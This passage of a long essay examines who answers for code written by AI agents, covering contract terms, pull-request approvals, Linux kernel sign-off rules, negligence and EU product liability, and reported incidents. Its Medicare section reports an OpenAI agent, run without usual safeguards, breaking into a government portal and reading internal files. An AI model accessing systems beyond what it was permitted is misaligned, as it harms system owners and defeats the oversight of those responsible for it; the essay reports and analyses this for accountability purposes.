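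StrongDM's own field, access permissions, is harder to judge. People can state many of the rules exactly, for example that former employees may not open company files, and a proof or a large set of tests could cover every combination of roles. But a mistaken permission may go unnoticed until somebody abuses it. People should at least write the forbidden cases themselves, and if the code that grants access is short, it makes sense to spend an hour reading it.

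## What contracts, sign-offs and approvals record

Anyone accountable for code an agent wrote, whether or not they have read it, may have to show a manager, a customer or a court what they checked. They can usually cite the toolmaker's terms, the approval on the pull request and, in many open-source projects, a line the contributor added to sign the change.

### What toolmakers' terms assign to users

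Christoph Treude's *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (May 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The policies generally give users both rights in the output and responsibility for it. OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in the output and requires them to evaluate the output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". Anthropic also assigns its rights in the output to users and tells them that they use the service at their own risk.

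Treude thinks this made sense when a model only suggested code to a programmer who was watching closely. The terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the service, however many steps it took unsupervised, and they don't separate asking for a change from approving or merging it. They can therefore establish that the online shop, not the toolmaker, is responsible for the members' discount, but not whether the reviewer, the manager or the person who gave the task should explain it, because all three work for the shop.

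Programmers also rarely see these duties while they work. The duties are in legal documents that somebody accepted when opening the account, so they are poor evidence that anyone checked anything.

### Whether a check is compulsory, and who performs it

In *Where Accountability Lives*, a preprint revised in September, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared such terms with what toolmakers' manuals describe. They archived 121 items, including documentation for four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages on GitHub's controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, planning, writing the code, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying.

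None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of these events in the programming sense. Where "approval" appears, for instance, it means something like written consent to transfer the contract. The manuals describe the individual steps and the terms assign responsibility for output in general, but neither refers to the other.

Farrag and Saber classified safeguards by whether the product requires the check before it proceeds and whether a person does the checking. They had first tried to sort safeguards into those that a product enforces, those that its maker only advises and those that nobody mentions, but this failed because a product can enforce a check that no person performs.

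| | A person checks | A program or agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work stops until the check happens** | A required approval from a colleague | Required automated tests; Cursor's agent approving changes below a set risk level |
| **Work can continue without it** | Advice to review before merging | Cursor's Bugbot, which points out possible faults |

Someone can complete a compulsory check without reviewing the work. By default, GitHub won't run its automated workflows on a pull request from Copilot's agent until somebody with permission to edit the project clicks a button. GitHub advises people to review the code first, but they can click the button without reading it. Most compulsory checks also apply only if a company chooses to have them. Of the 15 that Farrag and Saber tabulate, customers can turn 13 on or off, or let some people bypass them.

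### When an agent gives the approval

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, updated in August 2026, makes users responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Cursor also offers a product, PR Routing & Approval, that can do this evaluation. Its agent assesses each pull request and approves those that meet the company's criteria and don't exceed the risk level the company has set. The agent doesn't approve a pull request if a reviewing agent has found something that needs a person's attention. Cursor warns in its documentation that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

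Bots have approved pull requests for years, usually under a rule that somebody wrote once, such as accepting small library updates when the tests pass. Applying such a rule doesn't involve assessing the code. Cursor's agent assesses each change, so an approval can now rest on a judgement that no person made.

A customer who is responsible for evaluating suggestions can leave the evaluation to a colleague or to Cursor's agent and still be responsible for it, much as Gillum remained responsible for connections he had left to the steel company. Farrag and Saber accept that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, the clause and the product do not contradict each other. They object that the stored approval looks the same whether a person or the agent made the judgement, so it is not evidence of which one did.

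GitHub's audit log, which records who did what, has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent. But a Cursor automation uses the credentials of the person who set it up until the company moves it to a shared account, and Farrag and Saber found no statement that GitHub would mark that account as an agent. An approval by the automation could therefore appear to come from the person who set it up, even if they were not working at the time.

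So the user still has the duty, but whoever set the risk level, perhaps months ago, can probably explain only that choice, not why a particular change to the discount rules seemed safe.

The products have changed since Farrag and Saber collected their documents on 16 August. According to GitHub's documentation then, Copilot's cloud agent could not approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who had requested a change could not approve it either. On 1 September, GitHub announced that administrators could allow Copilot's code reviewer, a separate feature, to approve pull requests. The setting is off by default. Another GitHub page, which Farrag and Saber read on 10 September, describes a feature that lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow.

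### GitHub's terms for individuals and companies

GitHub's terms for individual users make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating AI output before they use it. The AI terms for companies with volume licences, which GitHub replaced in March 2026, do not include this duty. They make the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent you create", but GitHub created the agent that opens pull requests in the customer's project.

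Farrag and Saber searched for 21 expressions that might state a duty to check. They found nine of them in the individual terms and none in the company AI terms. Two related company agreements each contained one, but neither use imposed a duty to check.

The difference might arise because consumer contracts often spell out duties that commercial contracts leave to general law, though some commercial contracts spell them out too. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms each contain six of the expressions. Sourcegraph, another maker of coding tools, tells business customers that they are "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use", and GitHub could have done the same. The duty may be in Microsoft's product terms, which GitHub's agreement refers to but Farrag and Saber did not retrieve.

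The customers likely to run the most agents may not have agreed to any clause that expressly requires them to check the output. Even without one, general law may require a company to check its code.

### What an approval proves

In everything they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record designed to show that a user had carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log shows that somebody submitted a review, but not what they examined or whether they approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. Someone who reads every line and merges the change without submitting a review leaves no sign of having read it.

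Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody can tell from the published record who endorsed the change and on what basis. They seem to be wrong about who endorsed it, because GitHub also shows approvals on the pull request itself, where they normally stay visible long after the merge. Review comments there can show that somebody examined part of the code. Farrag and Saber are right about the basis, because an approval, like an engineer's seal, identifies who accepted the work but not what they knew about it. They acknowledge that this was true long before agents existed.

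Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests written by agents. Of the merged ones, 5.5% showed no visible interaction, and a third of the rejected ones had no observable reason for rejection. However, the lack of a record doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

The classification of safeguards held up well when a second person repeated it without seeing the original labels. The two coders agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a check was compulsory and on 11 of 12 about who performed it. Some agreement would occur by luck, so Farrag and Saber report Cohen's kappa:

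κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first question, observed agreement was 0.92 and chance agreement was about 0.60, which gives a kappa of 0.81. Kappa for the second question was 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With so few decisions, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, from 0.44 to 1 for the first question and from 0.28 to 1 for the second.

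Claims about what the documents leave out did much worse. Later readers refuted five of the eight that Farrag and Saber tested. For example, the first coding missed a Claude Code mode that by default blocks merging a pull request no human has approved. A third coder's reading supports the claim that no record shows the check was done, but the earlier refutations are a reason for some caution. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, it leaves out OpenAI's Codex, and it covers what companies publish, which may differ from what their customers do.

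### What a sign-off certifies

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, whom they can't discipline as an employer could. Many instead ask contributors to sign each change. In the Linux kernel, contributors add a line reading "Signed-off-by" and their name. The line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that the contributor wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. It doesn't certify that the code works or that the contributor understands it.

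The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the sign-off line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human who submits the change must also review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The kernel project uses several models to review submitted changes, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), but a model's review doesn't replace the signature.

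A signed line looks the same whether or not the signer reviewed the change. But it gives maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel, someone to question before they accept the change. Maintainers are a forum in Bovens's sense, and they can impose an effective consequence by refusing the code. Few customers of a software company can question a change and refuse it in this way.

### The tag that most patches lacked

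The Linux kernel 7.0 documentation also asked contributors to disclose AI assistance by adding an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. In July 2026, Corbet posted *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Corbet, 2026), a change by Christian Brauner that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave companies free advertising and reviewers little information. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

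On 8 October, maintainers at the project's annual summit agreed to drop the tag, and the current rules no longer mention it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, had carried it. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now used language models. Although that guess counts contributors rather than changes, the tag was clearly missing from a lot of AI-assisted work, so anyone who took an untagged patch to be human work would often have been wrong. Some contributors left it off because they had never read the rule, and others because they feared a backlash.

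Linus Torvalds, who created and leads Linux, wants contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued for a new way to disclose AI use, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers. His standard is a good one for accountability, because someone who understands the code can answer for it even if an agent wrote every line.

But a maintainer can't tell from a patch whether the contributor understands it. In the mailing-list discussion *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, some maintainers said they used AI disclosures to decide how to review a patch, and one also used them to set priorities. The summit preserved this use of disclosure by suggesting that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, which accompanies the patches but isn't part of the program's permanent history.

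LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that people who later find a serious defect won't easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused it. Investigators could still look for a cover letter in the public mailing-list archives, though that would be harder than finding a tag in the commit history. Finding the person who signed the change would matter more for accountability, and the change still carries that person's sign-off line.

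### Requiring understanding or banning AI code

The LLVM compiler project's AI policy comes closer to requiring answerability. Contributors may use AI tools, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to review it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. The policy is partly meant to protect maintainers from having to do the checking that contributors skipped. Maintainers can also test a contributor's understanding simply by asking about the code.

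NetBSD, another operating system, has barred AI-generated code since 2024, according to the Russian news article *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Its guidelines presume that such code is tainted, or of doubtful copyright status, and contributors need written permission from the project's core team to add any. Like the Developer Certificate of Origin, the ban is mainly about where code comes from. That doesn't show whether contributors understand the code, since someone can write code by hand, or copy it from another program, without understanding it.

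A ban also depends on contributors' honesty. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that when kernel developers discussed a ban in 2025, Kees Cook called it "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". The later history of the Assisted-by tag supports him on enforcement, because if most people left out a harmless label, some would presumably also break a ban that took away a useful tool.

### What a better record would contain

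Treude wants tools to record the prompts, the agent's actions and the model version behind each change. In the members' discount case, such a log might show when the agent found the old voucher rule and that it decided to follow the rule, but not what any person knew. Farrag and Saber recommend that platforms record approvals separately from comments and make clear when an agent gave one. That should take little work, and a forum would at least know whether there was a person to question.

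Kernel developers suggested ways to describe the human's part. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, had taught an agent to note what it had been used for, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". In a message that Brauner (2026) answered, another developer proposed comments ranging from translating the description of a change to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Submitters are unlikely to use that last comment, although reviewers would want to know if it applied. Brauner preferred to let each part of the kernel set its own rules.

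Even a cryptographic signature would prove only who signed the code, not whether they had read it. Signatures can also stop matching the code they cover. In April 2026, Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal for cryptographically signed records of AI involvement. Each signature covered an exact version of the code, but maintainers usually apply an emailed patch to a version that has since changed, so most signatures would have become invalid.

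More promisingly, the kernel's instructions for AI assistants that fix bugs require them to say explicitly when they couldn't build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on untested ones. People who approve changes could likewise write down what they checked and what they didn't. For the discount, a useful note would be: "Placed a €100 trial order as a member during the sale. Total was €70. Did not test vouchers."

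Nobody could truthfully have written this note about the faulty code, which charged €80. A reviewer who hadn't seen the advertisement would have had to write that they didn't know what members should pay, and somebody could then have told them before the sale. The note is also easier to verify than "reviewed and approved", because anyone can repeat the trial order.

Farrag and Saber mention the objection that reading code leaves no natural trace, so a compulsory record would show that reviewers complied, not that they used judgement. This risk is real, because reviewers in a hurry would paste the same sentence into every note, and an agent could write a convincing one for them. A company can reduce the risk by asking for notes only where a mistake would be serious, and by having a colleague sometimes question the approver about what they wrote. It should keep the notes with the code's history,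 since the voucher rule may cause trouble long after GitHub's 180 days have passed.

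## Who bears the consequences when delegated work fails

A record of what someone checked matters most after the work fails. Customers may then want refunds, a manager may want to know who was careless, and in rare cases a prosecutor may open a case. These consequences often fall on different people.

In the members' discount case, the shop owes its members a total of €50,000, however carefully anyone reviewed the change. The reviewer almost certainly owes the members nothing, because the members' contract was with the shop. But the reviewer may lose a bonus or a job over the mistake, while the manager who cancelled the trial orders loses neither.

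Courts decide how far the firm and the individual are each legally liable. They hear both sides and usually take months or years. Managers and colleagues decide who is blamed at work, often within days and on much less evidence.

### What reasonable care requires

Most claims over careless work rely on the law of negligence. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them a loss as a result. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonably competent person in the same position, so people who did their best can still be negligent. Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which is one reason the members would rely on the shop's promise instead.

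The standard of reasonable care for someone who uses an AI agent is unsettled. In a Cambridge computer science lecture, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) asks whether an engineer is negligent for not finding a vulnerability in code that a "black box" wrote. Khachaturov, who is not a lawyer, leaves the question open.

American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

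*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the agent had a 1 in 20 chance of getting the sale price wrong, and the mistake would cost €50,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × €50,000 = €2,500. A trial order that would reveal the mistake takes a few minutes and costs perhaps €15, so it was careless to skip it. Two weeks of an engineer's time to prove the discount code correct might cost €4,000, which is more than the expected loss, so the shop could reasonably do without that.

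Nobody knows *P* very well for a particular agent and task, and it may change with the next version of the model. This hardly matters for cheap precautions. The trial order would have been worth €15 even if the agent got only one price in 3,000 wrong. But the formula is much less useful for deciding whether someone must read 1,000 lines of code that have passed every test.

Courts consider what is customary but don't have to accept it, so a company might not escape liability for an unread change by showing that many others no longer read theirs. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios. But reasonable care doesn't require success. Many people in the silent-defect experiment looked beyond the required checks and still missed the defect,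 and a court might well find that some of them had been careful enough.

Companies have had little success blaming the AI system itself. Khachaturov describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that misinforms a customer isn't quite the same as an agent that writes a faulty program. But the airline's argument seems unlikely to work better for code. The tribunal also didn't need to find out which employee had approved the chatbot, because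 it was judging the company.

### Liability without fault in the EU

A company that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

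Suppose an AI agent writes the program that deletes inactive accounts from a company's app for storing family photographs. The program treats customers as inactive if they haven't ordered anything recently, so some customers who look at their photographs every week lose them. The company could be liable even if an expert had read every line, because a careful review is no defence.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for some kinds of damage:

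| Failure | Could the injured person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A faulty heating controller lets the pipes in a flat freeze and burst | Yes, for the damage to the flat |
| An app deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, for the destruction of data they don't use professionally |
| An app deletes a self-employed designer's work files | No, because the data are professional |
| A shop overcharges its members by €10 | No, because the loss is only financial |

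The directive puts liability on manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. The manufacturer of the photo app is the company that developed it, not the company's employees, regardless of which tool wrote the code. However, a self-employed programmer who sells an app could be a manufacturer.

The customers would have more trouble claiming against the maker of the coding agent. They would have to show that the agent itself was defective, and an agent that chose a plausible reading of a vague instruction may have been as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. They could argue instead that the code it wrote was a defective component of the app, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that bare source code doesn't count as a product.

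Customers of the photo app couldn't normally inspect its code. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the customer shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and having somebody who understands the code would help.

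The company can escape liability by proving one of several defences. Two of them matter most for software:

- **The defect probably appeared after the product went on the market.** This defence fails if the defect came from software or an update that was still within the manufacturer's control. A company that updates its app every week therefore can't rely on the first version having been safe.
- **Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.** The photo company could hardly claim this, because anyone who read `last_order` could have discovered the problem. It makes no difference that its own reviewer had only fifteen minutes.

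Contract terms can't limit what a company owes the injured person, so disclaimers like those in toolmakers' terms would not block claims by the photo app's customers. Such disclaimers may still affect how businesses divide the cost between themselves.

### When the new rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many guides still give 9 December, the date in the original text, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new directive. Agents make it easier to change old programs extensively, so more of those programs may come under the new rules.

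Each member state must also put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. If a country is late, injured people generally can't use the directive itself against a private company and must rely on existing national law.

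National laws also differ in places. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A German court might therefore ask the maker of an AI tool for its records of what an agent did, though the maker could refuse to reveal trade secrets.

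The EU had planned a second directive to make it easier to sue over AI under fault-based rules such as negligence, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) notes that fault-based claims remain a matter for national law. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products under strict liability, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

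### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act seem at first to cover the approval of an agent's code. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is quite close to the assumption about a reviewer in the fourth premise.

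But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and a system is high-risk mostly because of its purpose, such as choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit or keeping a regulated product safe. Writing software is not a listed purpose. If a company had an agent rank its job applicants, the duties would cover that use. If the agent instead wrote the code for a separate AI system that ranks applicants, the duties would cover that system, and the person overseeing it would watch how it treats applicants. Neither article would require anyone to review the agent's code, although other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to be accurate and tested.

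### Whether the person who signed off takes the blame

Seemann expects individual engineers to bear the consequences, regardless of companies' legal liability. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, a March 2026 post on his ploeh blog, he considers who might answer for a bug that costs millions of euros or somebody's life. A language model can't answer for it. He expects the company that makes the model to say that nobody was supposed to use it without supervision, and the engineer's manager to say that the engineer was the one paid to understand the technology. Seemann thinks the scapegoat is usually someone at the bottom of the organisation, and warns that an engineer could even go to prison.

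James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped develop software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and kept its pollution within the legal limits only during the test. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in 2017 a US court sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

Liang's case shows that working on a company project doesn't protect an engineer from prosecution. It is a poor guide to honest mistakes, because he knew what the software was for, whereas an engineer who approves an agent's faulty code usually doesn't know about the fault. Some countries do punish gross negligence that causes a death, so someone who released software for a medical device without reading the code, despite repeated warnings, might be at real risk of prosecution, but the reviewer of the members' discount is not.

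Punishment at Volkswagen also reached higher levels of the organisation. The company pleaded guilty and paid billions of dollars, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, received seven years in prison, more than Liang.

When failed work leads to a claim for compensation, the engineer's employer usually pays. In common-law countries, employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This is called vicarious liability. The employee may be liable too, but claimants nearly always prefer to claim from the employer, which has more money and is often insured. In an English case from 1957, an insurer that had paid for a lorry driver's carelessness recovered the money from the driver. Insurers later agreed not to do this to employees except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. Freelancers who deliver an AI agent's code under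 their own contracts usually have no employer to pay for them.

Insurance may also change how companies review code. Khachaturov predicts that insurers will raise premiums for unverified AI code and ask for records showing that a human was in the loop. Like an approval, such a record wouldn't prove that the human understood the code.

Seemann is more convincing about blame at work. Vicarious liability determines who pays the customer, but it doesn't stop a manager from dismissing the person whose name is on the approval. That person may be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. Employment law may protect them from unfair dismissal, but it won't restore their reputation with colleagues. Companies rarely publish such decisions, so it is unknown how often managers dismiss someone after an agent's mistake.

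### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon reportedly made its senior engineers accountable for more AI-assisted work by requiring them to sign off every such change by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a report by the Financial Times, which had obtained an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Treadwell told staff that the availability of Amazon's site had "not been good recently". An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with the help of generative AI, and attributed it partly to best practices and safeguards not yet being fully established.

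Amazon disputed much of this. A spokesperson told IT Brew (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*) that only one of the outages was related to AI, none involved AI-generated code, and Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, was not involved.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An "AI-assisted" change may contain no AI-written code, since an engineer might type a harmful command after getting bad advice from a chatbot. But a "trend" suggests more than one incident, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the briefing. Large outages also happen without AI. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two in the same week of November 2026. One affected Microsoft's office services, and the other stopped all departing flights in the United States for over four hours. Routine changes set off both, and nobody has linked either to AI.

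Treadwell explained the problem to Amazon's staff and a spokesperson gave journalists a few sentences, but customers got no full public account of what had failed. They presumably had orders fail or get delayed, and Amazon presumably lost sales. Amazon judged its own conduct, and neither The Decoder nor IT Brew mentions anyone being punished.

Amazon reportedly responded to the outages by requiring senior engineers to sign off on colleagues' changes. This put the burden on people who may have had nothing to do with the outages, since an engineer who approves a change can be blamed if it fails. If Amazon didn't also give these engineers more time for reviews, the requirement mainly made blame easier to assign.

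### The Medicare portal

A better-documented case is an OpenAI agent's breach of a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Here OpenAI was both the agent's developer and its user. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events, largely from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

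OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff found the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach eight days later.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's explanation to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and called the breach accidental. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, but accepted that its response "was not good enough", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. That reason is weak, because a company can warn a website's owner about a security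 hole before it fully understands how its agent got in. The reported testimony deals much more with the delay than with who decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards on live websites.

The committee could question Kwon and criticise OpenAI in public, and its chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". The government also ordered a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Services Australia, whose own website had been vulnerable, helped conduct it. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but it has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the review divided the fault between OpenAI and Services Australia.

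Services Australia had to investigate, repair the fault and take the portal offline. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past conduct. That review covers incidents affecting more than 100 organisations, and none of the money is compensation. No report mentions a fine or an employee being disciplined. Contrary to Seemann's prediction, the person who gave the agent its task has stayed anonymous, while a senior executive apologised.

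Accounts differ on why nobody has faced charges. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a rewrite of other outlets' reports, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, a reason that leaves open whether a crime occurred. When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer.

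Criminal law often requires someone to have intended the act or known about it, and in this case perhaps nobody did. The review therefore suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the developer of an AI model would commit the offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to find an employee who knew what the agent was doing, but a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable, a question that is also unsettled in negligence law. An online shop that only uses a coding agent would apparently not commit the offence, because it would apply to model developers.

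The Australian government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report incidents and create a regulator with the power to impose penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. That seems sensible, since Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

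## Where using a tool becomes giving up control

When a company looks for someone to answer for a failure, it may start with whoever approved the work. That person may have made a wrong decision, or they may have stopped making decisions long before, even though approvals were still in their name.

### Abdication and justified reliance

Abdication means keeping the formal role of decision-maker while giving up the knowledge needed to see a reason to refuse the work and the control needed to act on that reason.

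A person can rely on a tool without giving up control. A clerk who uses a calculator for salaries relies on it completely but would notice a monthly salary of €300,000. Reliance is justified if the person has strong enough grounds, given what is at stake, to expect the work to be right. It helps to ask someone who approved a change what problem would have made them reject it, and whether they would have noticed that problem. If they would have approved the change whatever the code did, they weren't deciding anything. This test applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition to one person.

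People can also give up a role along with the means of carrying it out. If a company announces that no human approves changes to its help pages, nobody is pretending to approve them, and the people who made that rule can answer for it. Abdication, where someone keeps the role but stops making the decisions, is worse because colleagues and customers believe that person is deciding.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), a paper on education, observes that abdication often happens through a series of reasonable local decisions. Willison describes something similar in his own work in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026). He admits that by May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for software in real use. He felt guilty about it and saw an element of "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to breaking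 a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each good result makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" on X in early February 2025 for a way of working in which programmers "forget that the code even exists". He accepted all of the model's changes without reading them and pasted error messages back without comment. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

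The term "vibe coding" spread quickly, and Collins English Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025, according to the literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Six weeks after Karpathy's post, Willison (2025) complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were already using the term for all programming with AI. He reserves it for building software with a language model without reviewing the code. If someone reviews the model's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it, he calls that software development. A second review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), found that the boundary remains unsettled and that some definitions include human supervision.

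Vibe coding isn't necessarily abdication. Karpathy didn't claim to have checked his weekend projects, and presumably nobody else depended on them. Willison encourages beginners to try vibe coding when the stakes are low, but tells them to be careful with passwords, private data and any service that could run up a large bill. By 2026, he was calling vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use. A programmer who approves AI-written code for a company's product without reading it has abdicated, unless they have other good evidence that it works.

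### Five places to draw the line

Programmers, professional bodies and governments draw the line between using a tool and giving up control in at least five places.

The simplest rule is that a person must read the work before it takes effect. The developers of PyTorch (2026), a widely used machine-learning library, don't accept unreviewed AI-generated code. Anyone who has many agents produce changes at once must do the initial reviews themselves.

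A stricter rule is that the person must understand the work well enough to explain it. Willison's "golden rule" in 2025 was that he wouldn't add code to a project if he couldn't explain to somebody else exactly what it did. LLVM asks much the same of its contributors, and North Carolina asks much the same of its engineers. Willison seems to have relaxed his rule since then.

Others care less about how a person came to trust the work, as long as the evidence that the work is right is proportionate to the harm it could do. *I still care about the code* takes roughly this approach to risk. People who test code without reading it can meet this standard. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, says one such workflow gave better results than any review-based workflow he has seen. Many teams already vary their checks with the risk. Of 203 developers surveyed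 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes.

NSPE holds licensed engineers to a standard of responsible charge, which requires them to have directed the important decisions from the start. The programmer ezyang (2026) makes a milder claim about software. If a model works alone for an hour, the code it produces isn't yet the programmer's own, and making it so takes effort. Being involved in every step makes this much easier, but ezyang accepts that people can catch up afterwards.

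The most permissive rule requires only that the person be able to refuse or reverse the work. Approval buttons and plans for undoing a release follow this rule. But *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a way to show programmers how an agent's changes fit into a project, points out that they must understand the project to tell whether they need to intervene.

### Six cases

These rules give different answers about the same work:

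- **Spelling:** an agent corrects a misspelt word on a help page, and the change merges automatically under a rule that a manager wrote.
- **Payroll:** a programmer requests a payroll program and accepts it unread because it passes its tests, which the agent also wrote.
- **Forwarding:** a developer has an agent write a change and sends it, unread, to a colleague for approval.
- **Steel:** an engineer has AI design a steel connection, checks the finished design and seals it.
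- **Threshold:** one agent approves another's change because its risk is below a level that a manager set a year ago.
- **Quota:** a reviewer must get through so many changes a day that there is no time to find a reason to refuse one.

The table applies each rule to the person in the case, or to the manager where no other person is involved.

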